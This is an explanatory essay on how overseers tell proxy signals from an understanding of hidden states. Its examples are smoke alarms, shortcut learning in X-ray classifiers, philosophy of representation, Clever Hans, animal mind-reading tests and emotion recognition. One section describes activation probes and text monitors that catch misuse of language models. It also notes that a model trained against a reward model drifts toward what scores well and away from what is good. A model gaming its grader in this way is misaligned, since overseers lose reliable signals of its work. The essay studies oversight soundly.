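# Detecting signs and understanding states in the oversight of AI systems and people

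## Hidden states, signals and two ways of acting on them

Overseers of people and machines mostly care about conditions they cannot observe. An interviewer hears a witness's answer but cannot observe whether the witness believes it. An engineer reads an AI system's output and has to infer what the system is aiming for. An overseer can act on an outward sign that tends to accompany the hidden condition, or work from an explanation of what the condition is, what causes it and what would change it. Household fire safety involves both methods and shows the difference more plainly than cases involving minds.

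### The alarm and the investigator

An ionisation smoke alarm contains a speck of americium-241, a radioactive metal. It gives the air in a small chamber an electric charge, which lets a weak current flow between two plates. Smoke particles attach to the charged molecules and reduce the current, which sets off the alarm. According to *Smoke detectors*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, the chamber responds to any airborne particle, not only smoke. Steam from a shower, for example, can set off the alarm.

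Cooking can also set off a smoke alarm. For *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) ran 120 cooking tests in a mock kitchen for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and no food caught fire in any of them. With the extractor hood off, frying bacon set off the newest alarms in 83% of trials. With the hood on, the figure fell to 25%, probably because the moving air thinned the particles. All of these new models had passed a certification test that required them to stay silent while hamburgers broiled.

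Smoke alarms are still useful. NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* reports that between 1975 and 2000 the share of homes with an alarm rose from under 10% to over 95%, while deaths from home fires fell by half. Alarms account for some of that fall, though presumably not all of it. But people who get a lot of false alarms tend to disable the device.

A fire investigator arrives later and does a different job. OSAC's *Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation in the United States* (2021), written by a committee of US forensic specialists, defines that job as determining a fire's origin, cause and development. The investigator forms hypotheses about where and how the fire began and tests them against the scene. This takes some knowledge, because the worst burn marks may be far from the origin. Once a whole room is alight, the fire burns most fiercely where fuel vapour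 meets incoming air, which may be beside a window on the far side of the room. An investigator who knows this can say roughly what marks the fire would have left if the window had been shut or the wind had come from another direction, and that steam would have left no char, whereas no part of the alarm corresponds to a window, the wind or a fire.

The fire is an *underlying state*, the hidden condition an overseer cares about. The airborne particles are a *proxy signal*, something observable that tends to accompany the state and that someone acts on in its place. A *detector*, such as the alarm, turns a proxy signal into a warning, a score or an action without representing what produces the signal. The investigator has a *state model*, an internal structure that represents the underlying state, its causes and what would change it. Philosophers dispute what it takes for a structure to represent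 anything. *Understanding*, in the modest sense that matters for oversight, is having a state model and using it to judge new cases. Checking a detector or an investigator requires *ground truth*, independent knowledge of whether the state was present. The researchers in the mock kitchen had it because they had fried the bacon.

A state model can still be wrong, or lack the detail a case needs. OSAC cites a 2012 survey in which 587 volunteer investigators studied photographs and data from a fire that had burned for one minute after the whole room ignited. Between 22% and 26% of their conclusions were wrong. Experts also don't always reason from a state model when they could. Investigators long took crazed glass, spalled concrete and large shiny blisters of char as signs of arson, but OSAC now says these have little value for determining a fire's cause. Investigators who went straight from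 crazed glass to arson were working as poor detectors, since heating tests showed that glass crazes when it cools fast, which may happen under a fire hose, and not when it heats fast.

### Three reasons a signal goes with a state

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in the 1950s that when two events occur together more often than chance would have it, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), either one of them causes the other or some earlier common cause produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the common cause with a barometer. The mercury often drops before a storm, yet the mercury does nothing to the weather; falling air pressure moves the mercury and brings the storm. If the barometer is broken and the mercury stays put while the pressure falls, the storm is exactly as likely as before. (Philosophers have offered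 counterexamples to the principle, some from quantum physics, but they do not bear on smoke or lies.)

In Reichenbach's own example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company eat together, and on one night in ten the food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 when the food is tainted and 0.1 when it isn't. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. A manager who learns that the leading man is ill can put the chance that the leading lady is ill too at 43%. Suppose the two instead eat at separate restaurants with the same standards of hygiene. Tainted food still makes people ill, so illness remains a sign of bad food. But the manager can no longer infer anything about the leading lady from the leading man's illness, because that inference depended on the shared meal, and her chance of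 being ill goes back to 17%.

A signal can also correlate with a state only because of how the data were collected. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples) on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They graded the networks by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but sorting those images by hospital alone scores 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health, and 0.815 on images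 from a third system, in Indiana.

None of that proves that the network was using the image to identify the hospital, though another network could do so for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The better evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues resampled the data. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When the researchers made the rate ten times higher at one hospital than at the other, the network's score rose for the training hospitals but not for Indiana. The hospital was a *confounder*, something that varies along with the state in the data, so that a detector may track it instead. The hospital affected how the images looked, but its link to pneumonia in the training data came from combining two sets of images. It was therefore not a common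 cause of the image's appearance and the diagnosis, since being scanned at Mount Sinai does not give anyone pneumonia.

Researchers call this failure shortcut learning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as relying on a convenient cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation and that fails when it is removed or reversed, or when the location changes. It also occurs with diseases other than pneumonia. The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

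A correlation that is a coincidence in the data lasts only as long as the data keep coming from the same places in the same proportions. A correlation produced by a common cause is more reliable, since air pressure will go on moving mercury and bringing storms, but it fails when the cause's link to either the signal or the outcome changes. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of the signals available to a predictor was tied to the outcome only through a shared cause. When that signal's relation to the shared cause switched sign in a new environment, the predictor's error rose about eighteenfold. Training on more data from the old environment did not help, but a predictor that left the signal out had nearly the same error in both environments.

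A signal caused by the state itself is often the safest kind, but it can mislead when the state causes it only through someone's response. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes how networks learn to use the drain as evidence of the disease. But the drain appears only after a doctor has treated the patient, so it is absent in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

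*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) presents a proposal from some statisticians to count a correlation as causal if it holds in every setting and as spurious if it varies. This rule is useful for prediction and avoids the need to describe how the data arose, but it is a loose guide to what causes what. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) points out that effects of a state can be unstable, and that signals linked to the state only through a common cause can be stable if the change of setting doesn't affect that cause. The kind of link therefore gives a first guess about a signal's stability, which depends on whether the change affects the route from state to signal. The detector does not contain knowledge of that route, so its designer or user needs it to judge in advance whether the signal will stay stable.

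### Rates, and what an alarm is worth

A detector's *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of cases with the state that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the state that it flags. The 83% figure is the false positive rate for bacon with the hood off. The kitchen tests can't give a detection rate because none of them included a fire. Most detectors produce a score and sound the alarm when it passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both rates.

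Neither rate gives the figure an overseer usually wants, the chance that the state is present once the alarm has gone off. That depends also on the *base rate*, how common the state is among the cases examined. Bayes' rule combines the three:

P(state | alarm) = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The leading lady's illness can serve as an alarm for tainted food. With a detection rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a base rate of 0.1, the chance that the food was bad when she falls ill is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If the restaurants improve until they serve bad food on only one night in a hundred, that chance falls to about 7%, even though the detection and false positive rates stay the same. AUROC also stays the same, because it compares one positive case with one negative case however rare the positives are.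 A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still give mostly false alarms.

### Signals from inside an AI system

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs are right. A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Each layer produces a long list of them for every token.

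An overseer who wants to catch a user planning a cyberattack can monitor a language model's text or its activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs, from an activation monitor, or *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over the tokens to get a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations, but they are fragile. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so they had to redesign the probes.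 Google now runs probes of this kind on Gemini, its main language model.

A *reward model* is a network that scores outputs. It learns from many judgments made by people or AI models, usually by picking the better of two responses. Developers then use its scores to train another AI model. Unlike the bacon in the smoke alarm example, which does not adapt to the alarm, a language model in training shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

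By the definitions above, a probe and a reward model both count as detectors unless someone shows that they contain more than a mapping from signal to score, and it is far from obvious what would show that. The cases that test the distinction go wrong at different points. Emotion-recognition software measures faces and reports feelings, which raises the question of *construct validity*, or whether a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Much of the trouble with the polygraph is the base rate, since liars may be rare among the people an agency screens. Training against a reward model puts pressure on the signal, and work that wins approval can diverge from work that is good. For probes, the question is whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates what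 a network represents from what it relies on. A reward model may well register that a response agrees with the user, but it might not prefer the response for that reason. A lie detector for a language model also has to account for what the model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The remaining disputes are practical and concern whether good control needs a state model at all and what an overseer may do to a person on the basis of a correlate.

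## What separates a detector from a state model

Anyone who claims that a probe or a reward model is more than a detector has to say what it has that a detector lacks. Philosophers of mind have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1970s, in trying to explain what makes a brain state *about* something. Psychologists ran into it when they tried to find out whether apes and dogs know what someone else can see. The philosophers' definitions come first because the experiments are hard to understand without them.

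### From indication to error

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation he called *indication*. The rings in a stump indicate the tree's age, whether or not anybody counts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an event R indicates a state of affairs C when C is the case and P(C | R) = 1, given certain background conditions. The link need not be a law of nature. An older version of the entry gives Dretske's example of a doorbell, which indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

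Indication cannot be mistaken, because by definition C is the case whenever R indicates it. An example from Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, shows why this is awkward. Suppose some unit in a farmer's brain becomes active when he faces a cow and occasionally when he faces a horse. P(cow | unit active) is then less than one, so the unit never indicated a cow, and its response to the horse doesn't count as an error. It indicated "cow or horse", which was true both times. Anything else that can activate the unit, such as a large dog, also becomes part of what it correctly indicates.

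Dretske tried to solve this problem by appealing to function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a signal can likewise have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. On this account, R represents C when R has the function of indicating C, and it misrepresents when R occurs without C. A designer can supply the function, as with a thermostat, but in an animal it has to come from natural selection or learning. When the farmer's unit becomes active, he fetches a milking stool, which is rewarded if the animal is a cow. The reward strengthens the connection between the unit and fetching the stool. Because cows produced the reward and horses did not, the unit acquires the function of indicating cows, and if a horse later activates it, the unit misrepresents the horse as a cow. Dretske called this history a *structuring cause*. The active unit triggers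 the movement, but its past association with cows explains why the farmer fetches a stool rather than a saddle.

If a device represents whatever its makers designed it to detect, then a smoke alarm represents fire, and misrepresents it when steam from a hot shower sets it off. A probe that an engineer trained to flag cyberattacks would also represent them, and could also be wrong. The ability to be wrong therefore isn't enough to distinguish a state model from a detector.

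### What the frog's signal is about

A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond most of these are insects, but the frog will also flick its tongue at a pellet that an experimenter tosses past. It is hard to say whether the signal in the frog's visual system has the function of indicating food or of indicating small, dark, moving things. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake only if the function is to indicate food.

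Dretske himself illustrated this difficulty with bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. We can say that the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, in which case they misrepresented the water above. But we can equally say that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Natural selection does not settle which description is right, because the magnets indicate the sediment only by indicating the field.

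Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, proposed looking at whatever uses the signal. The frog's tongue mechanism evolved because it fed frogs, and it feeds them only when food is there, so on her theory the signal means that there is frog food at this place and time. Dretske proposed instead that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A farmer can learn to recognise a cow by its lowing, its smell or its tracks in the mud, so there is no fixed list of nearer signals that his state could be about instead. Critics answered that the list is complete once the creature dies, and that the rule excludes inborn perception. Dretske later dropped the rule as a general condition, and he was probably right to drop it as a theory of all mental content, but it suits an overseer better than Millikan's theory does. Deciding that a frog's signal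 means food does not change what the frog can do, whereas an engineer can test Dretske's condition by presenting a new signal of the same state and seeing what happens.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected to the whole attempt to explain representation in terms of correlation and function. Part of the problem lies in his distinction between two kinds of reliability, which Nanay explains in *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (2023). A signal R for a condition C can be reliable because it is seldom wrong when it occurs, so that P(C | R) is high, or because it seldom misses a case of C, so that P(R | C) is high. Dretske's definition requires the first kind, at least during the period in which selection or learning gives the signal its function, but evolution often favours the second at the expense of the first.

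Nanay describes one mouse that runs from anything that approaches, including the shadow of a plane, and another that waits until it smells cat and sees whiskers. Where whiskerless cats are common, the first mouse is more likely to survive, although nearly all its alarms are false. A frog can also benefit from a signal that is usually wrong. If an insect provides fifty times the energy a tongue flick uses (an invented figure), flicking gains energy on average whenever the chance of an insect is above 2%. Selection could therefore preserve a signal that was wrong nineteen times in twenty. Such a signal never indicated food in Dretske's strict sense, which requires a probability of one, so selection could not have favoured it for indicating food. Millikan's theory avoids this problem because it requires only that the signal matched the world often enough to benefit its user. Dretske sometimes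 wrote as if he would accept a probability below one, but he never worked out that version of his theory.

P(R | C) is the detection rate. Whoever sets the threshold on a probe trades this rate off against P(C | R), as natural selection did for the mouse.

### Ramsey's firing pin

William Ramsey doubts that signals like the frog's represent anything. He calls the idea that they do the "receptor notion". Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, defines it as the view that a state s represents p if p regularly and reliably causes s, and notes that Ramsey thinks it underlies talk of representation in frogs' fly-detecting cells and even in Venus flytraps.

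As Ward (2026) explains, Ramsey separates the question of what makes a state *function as* a representation from the question of what it represents. To function as a representation, a state has to do a certain job, roughly that of standing in for something else. A receptor does a different job, which is to react to one event and bring about another. The firing pin of a gun does the same. It moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its makers put it there for that purpose, but nobody explains a gunshot by supposing that the pin represents a finger. Ramsey (2007) concludes in the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems* that cognitive science has no use for the receptor notion. In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner state that has effects.

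Most philosophers who reply to Ramsey look for a role that would qualify receptors as representations. Akagi replies that scientists ascribe representations only to things they regard as organisms, which excludes the gun. But this makes the answer depend on how people regard a system, which is little help in finding out what a neural network contains. Rupert defends a version of Dretske's view on which an indicator becomes a mental representation when its link to something in the world helps to guide intelligent behaviour and it acquired that role through a distinctively cognitive process. He counts backpropagation of error, the method engineers use to train neural networks, as one such process. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson maintains that even a fixed link from input to output can play a representational role, and that experimenters can check this by intervening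 on the information a signal carries. For instance, if they moved a frog to a tank where all the small dark things are pellets, its nerves and tongue would work as before but it would starve, so its success in feeding had depended on the link between signal and food.

That seems right, but it gives an overseer no reason to trust the signal more, because the frog in the tank keeps flicking its tongue whether one calls the signal a thin representation or a relay.

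### Maps, and a difference of degree

Ramsey does accept another kind of representation. A road map is useful because the distances and directions between its marks match those between towns, and a traveller can use it to plan a route that nobody has driven. Philosophers call this a *structural representation*. On the usual account, which Morgan (2013) reports in *Representations gone mental*, it counts as a representation because it functions as an internal model of a distant system.

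Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that structural representations are different in kind from detectors, and that the match in structure is the "fuel of success". They rely on a theory of causation on which X is a cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y. If someone redrew a traveller's map a little at a time, the traveller would go wrong in corresponding ways. Moving a bridge two centimetres on the paper, for example, would send the traveller to the wrong bend in the river. The match between map and land therefore makes a causal difference to what the traveller achieves.

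Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. They argue that both depend on a correspondence between the representation and the world, so structural representations share any difficulties detectors have in giving content a causal role or in fixing what the content is. Even a thermostat shares some structure with what it detects. Its metal strip bends further as the room warms, so the order of the strip's positions matches the order of temperatures. Dretske's own later formulation pairs a range of internal states with a range of values in the world.

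Millikan gives examples at different points on the scale. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others, and the time and place of the splash correspond to the time and place of the danger. A honeybee's dance has more correspondences, since the direction and length of one part correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. A map has still more. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, goes further than Nirshberg and Shapiro and doubts that the notion of structural representation can do what its defenders want under any reading.

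A detector probably doesn't turn into something else at any particular point on that scale. But the large difference between the two ends matters in practice, because the amount of structure something has limits the questions a user can answer with it. A user can answer one question with a thermostat's strip, but 190 questions about which rooms adjoin with a floor plan of twenty rooms. Even a very good map is less than a state model, since a plan of a burnt house doesn't show how air fed the fire.

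### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. Hans also seemed able to read and tell the time. A panel of experts examined him in 1904 and correctly found no trickery. Von Osten believed in the horse's abilities, and Hans could answer strangers' questions when his owner was away.

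The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. When the questioner did not know, or when blinkers hid him, Hans was mostly wrong. Pfungst worked out that after asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened slightly when the count reached the right number. They did not know they were doing it. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could also make him start and stop by making the same movements on purpose, without giving him a sum.

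Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was a very good detector of his questioners' cues. As long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, observers couldn't tell from Hans's performance that he wasn't calculating, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only have strengthened their mistake. Pfungst discovered it by giving Hans sums without the cues, and then the cues without a sum.

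### Why watching behaviour may not settle it

Hans evidently could not add, but he may have known what his questioners were expecting, or he may only have learned when to stop. Modern research on whether animals attribute mental states to others faces a more general form of this difficulty, known as the logical problem. The American psychologist Daniel Povinelli has pressed it most forcefully.

1. No animal observes another's mental state directly. It has only outward cues, such as open eyes, a turned head or a clear line between the eyes and an object.
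2. An animal that reads minds must therefore go from the cues to a mental state (she sees the food) and from there to a prediction (she will take it).
3. Another animal could go from the same cues to the same prediction by a rule about behaviour, with no mental state in between.
4. So for any experiment in which the cues are available, a set of behavioural rules predicts whatever mind reading predicts.

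The conclusion is that no number of such experiments can tell the two animals apart. This does not show that animals cannot read minds, or that they are likely to be following the rules.

A study of great apes shows how hard the problem is to get rid of. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans first learned to unlock two boxes. A man then put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. Half of the apes saw the man watch the move, while for the other half he was out of the room. In both cases he then tugged at the empty box and looked helpless. If he wrongly thought the object was still inside, an ape could help by opening the other box. If he knew it was gone, he presumably wanted the empty box for some other reason. Apes opened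 the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when he had missed the move and in 53.1% when he had watched it. Only the first figure was well above chance.

The apes' help depended on what the man had witnessed, but they could see whether he was in the room. A rule such as "if he was away when the thing moved, open the new box" would yield the same result. The assistant's furtive behavior in only one condition could also have been a cue. Buttelmann and colleagues point out that an ape might treat the man as ignorant without thinking he had a false belief. They make a similar criticism of an earlier ape experiment, which subjects could have passed by expecting the man to go to the last place he had seen the object.

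One answer to Povinelli is that an intervening state requires fewer links than direct rules. Suppose an animal responds to four cues of attention (open eyes, body orientation, an unobstructed view, daylight) in three ways, by following a gaze, begging, or stealing. Linking each cue directly to each response takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all four cues feed into one internal state, "she can see it", and that state drives all three responses, only 4 + 3 = 7 links are needed, and any new cue the animal links to the state can immediately affect every response. The difference grows as cues and responses are added. This is a good reason to expect an intervening state in a clever animal, but evolution doesn't always produce the simplest mechanism, and twelve links are few for a brain.

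### The goggles test

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment that challenges the third premise by removing the cues. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in colour, and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. Later it meets somebody wearing one of them. Nothing about the wearer's face or posture shows whether she can see, and the animal has never watched anyone behave in such goggles, so it has no rule about them. It can rely only on its memory of whether it could see through goggles of that colour. If it treats a wearer as able to see only when she has on the pair it could see through, it has apparently used its own experience as a guide to someone else's.

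Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) review earlier tests of the idea in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer*. Meltzoff and Brooks let 18-month-old infants wear either ordinary blindfolds or trick ones that looked solid but were transparent from inside. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards a toy, infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed her "gaze" more often. Karg and colleagues got a mixed result with chimpanzees. The apes' experience of masks did not affect whether they followed the gaze of a person wearing one, but in a competitive task they preferred to steal food from under a lid that the experimenter could not see through.

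Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of apes watching a film. In the film, a man went behind a barrier as someone else hid an object and then moved it. Some of the apes had learned beforehand that the barrier was see-through from close up, and others had learned that it was opaque. The apes that had learned it was opaque looked more often at the place where the man would search if he had not seen the move. Both groups saw the same film, so the man's behaviour cannot explain the difference.

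Lonardo and colleagues ran their own version with 92 pet dogs in two experiments. The first used 32 dogs and two tunnels, one blue and one yellow. One tunnel contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one, and neither screen was visible from the dog's starting position. Each dog first explored the tunnels from the experimenter's side of the room. To check the dogs' memory, the experimenter then hid behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through. In the main test, she looked three times between the dog and one of the tunnels, which had a bucket at its far end, and held her gaze there for ten seconds. A dog that understood what she could see should have followed her gaze more readily through the transparent screen, but the type of screen made no significant difference to how long the dogs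 looked towards the bucket. In the second experiment, the dogs had a chance to steal forbidden food, and they did not prefer to start where the opaque screen blocked her view.

The dogs remembered which screen was which when they wanted to see for themselves, so forgetting does not explain the result. They may have found the arrangement confusing, and a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Still, in experiments where cues are available, dogs are very good at distinguishing open eyes from closed ones, a person facing them from one turned away, and light from darkness. A good detector of attention would also make these distinctions, and would fail as these dogs did once the familiar cues were gone.

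Passing the test is not conclusive either. An ape might have learned that things behind a certain barrier are out of reach for any creature on the other side, and applied that rule without any notion of seeing. Lonardo and colleagues answer that a barrier is opaque only relative to an eye in a particular place, so the ape must have learned at least something about sight. In any case, an ape that applies what it learned from its own experience to a stranger in a film has gone well beyond a list of rules about how people behave.

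### What would count inside a neural network

Unlike ape researchers, engineers can open the system up. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition of a "world model" for that purpose. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the data that a network receives about it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations. Those activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g that reads from them a simplified description of the world φ(w), so that

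g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In the paper's example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner by camera. The world is the living room, and φ(w) is the robot's place on a floor plan. The network also *uses* the world model if its output to the motors can be worked out from the floor plan alone. Both g and φ have to be simple because otherwise the definition would be empty. A complicated enough g could extract almost anything from almost any activations, and the result would be due to g rather than the network.

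Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already roughly show which capital belongs to which country, so finding such facts in a language model's activations may reveal little about what the network has done.

They also refuse to infer a world model from good performance. A programmer could write a table that lists every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses and the resulting board. The table would never be wrong, but it would be odd to call it a model of the game.

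Their definition is deliberately minimal, requiring only that the network represent how things stand, not what would happen if someone acted. Other researchers reserve the term for systems that predict the results of actions, or that represent causes and probabilities. The kind of state model that matters for oversight is closer to these stronger versions. Li and colleagues discuss a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and they count it as a model of the writer's state of mind. It would not be a state model of annoyance, because one number cannot represent both how annoyed a customer is and how a refund would change that.

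### Four working criteria

The philosophy and the experiments together suggest four things to look for. Each is a matter of degree, and none is a definition.

A system with a state model should respond correctly to *new signals of the same state*, which is Dretske's demand for new routes. A fire investigator who has never seen a melted light bulb can work out what it reveals about heat, while a smoke alarm cannot respond to anything that doesn't affect its chamber. A large detector can appear to pass this test if the supposedly new signal was in its training data, which is hard to rule out for a language model trained on much of the public internet.

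A state model should also respond correctly to *familiar signals without the state*. A detector can imitate a state model most easily in these cases, because its designer can collect the known false alarms and train against them. The next false alarm may still be of a new kind, as bacon was for the NIST smoke alarms.

A state model should correctly predict the results of *interventions*, where someone changes a cause or blocks the path from state to signal, as Pfungst did with blinkers. A detector can do this for interventions that resemble ones on record, but it has more trouble with combinations. A lookup table for noughts and crosses is feasible because players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, so a system that handles an arbitrary sample of them correctly is unlikely to have stored them all.

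Finally, *one structure should serve several tasks*. The investigator uses the same idea of a fire to find its origin, predict where char will be and advise on fire doors. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, since a bundle of separate detectors could do all the tasks. Someone has to alter the internal structure and see whether the answers change together. A single detector wired to a siren, a sprinkler and a telephone would also pass that test, so this criterion is informative only for a system that has done well on the other three.

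In principle, a large enough detector could match a state model on any finite set of behavioural tests, as Povinelli argues. The tests can still make the detector explanation more complicated, provided that the tester picks cases the detector's builders did not foresee.

A system that met all four criteria would understand only in a thin sense. Philosophers often require more, such as a conscious grasp of what one's thoughts mean or the ability to give reasons for them. The older Stanford entry notes that even theories like Dretske's and Millikan's do not try to explain how anyone grasps meaning, which plausibly requires representations *of* meanings and not just representations that have them. A program that simulates fires well enough to calculate what closing a door would have done could meet the criteria without experiencing heat or knowing that it was simulating anything.

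## Emotion recognition and whether the measurement means what it says

Emotion-recognition software labels a picture or video of a face with a word such as "angry", or scores it for each of several emotions. Its uses include testing advertisements and watching drivers for signs of stress. In 2018 Microsoft offered to detect anger, contempt and other emotions from video, saying that particular facial expressions communicate them in every culture. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, cite that offer as an example of the widespread belief that a face shows what a person feels. How well such a product's "anger" score measures anger is a question of construct validity, and psychologists had developed ways to investigate such questions long before the software was sold.

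### What construct validity asks

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a *construct* as an attribute, such as anxiety or hostility, that psychologists suppose people have and that affects how they do on a test. In the paper's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating can use that figure without interpreting it. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to deal with other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results favour anxiety over ambition.

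Expert opinion may not settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating is another sign of rigidity, and perhaps no better than the test. A test that matched the psychiatrist every time might measure only how patients come across to psychiatrists, which Cronbach and Meehl call "social stimulus value to psychiatrists".

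A measure can also become more reliable than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. They later found that thermometers were more consistent than touch and gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually, the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. Emotion recognition can likewise overcome unreliable initial labels if someone does the later work of testing its consistency and explaining why it works. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists do this work for their own measures.

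Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for inferring emotions from faces. *Reliability* is how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, such as P(scowl | anger), the detection rate of a scowl. *Specificity* requires that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. *Generalisability* requires both results to hold for other people, cultures and settings. The fourth criterion, which they call *validity* in a narrower sense, is independent evidence that the person really was angry, and studies almost never address it. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% or more as strong support for the common belief that faces show emotions, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. These thresholds come partly from researchers sympathetic to that belief.

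### How a network learns to label faces

Developers of emotion recognition systems start by collecting images of faces. For an early collection in 1998, ten Japanese women posed six expressions. Researchers later took clips from films, and then began searching the web for emotion words and keeping the pictures that came up. AffectNet, one of the most popular collections, contains about a million web images. Annotators labelled 291,651 of them by hand, choosing one of eight categories for each face. A neural network then assigns a probability to each category, and training adjusts the network until the annotators' choices get high probabilities.

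Let *x* be the image, *y* the annotators' label and *s* what the person felt. Training fits P(*y* | *x*), and test accuracy is the share of new images on which the network's answer matches *y*. Neither uses *s*. A network with 100% accuracy would read feelings from those images exactly as well as the annotators did, but the test does not measure how well they did.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reserves "facial expression recognition" for identifying the expression a face displays, and uses "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer a hidden state such as felt emotion or pain. Annotators for the main benchmarks label the displayed expression.

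The gap between detecting signs of emotion and understanding what someone feels is easiest to see in a dataset where nobody felt anything. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) used image generators to make faces from written prompts, such as a request for a woman of 70 who seems to feel triumph. Annotators with psychology degrees rated 2,500 of the faces from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions, with four ratings per image. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well about elation and anger, but no better than chance about interest. A network called EmpathicInsight-Face agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Schuhmann and colleagues call this expert-level performance, and on their task it was, but there was no felt emotion against which to check either the network's ratings or the annotators'.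 They add that a network can imitate human judgments without grasping the emotion.

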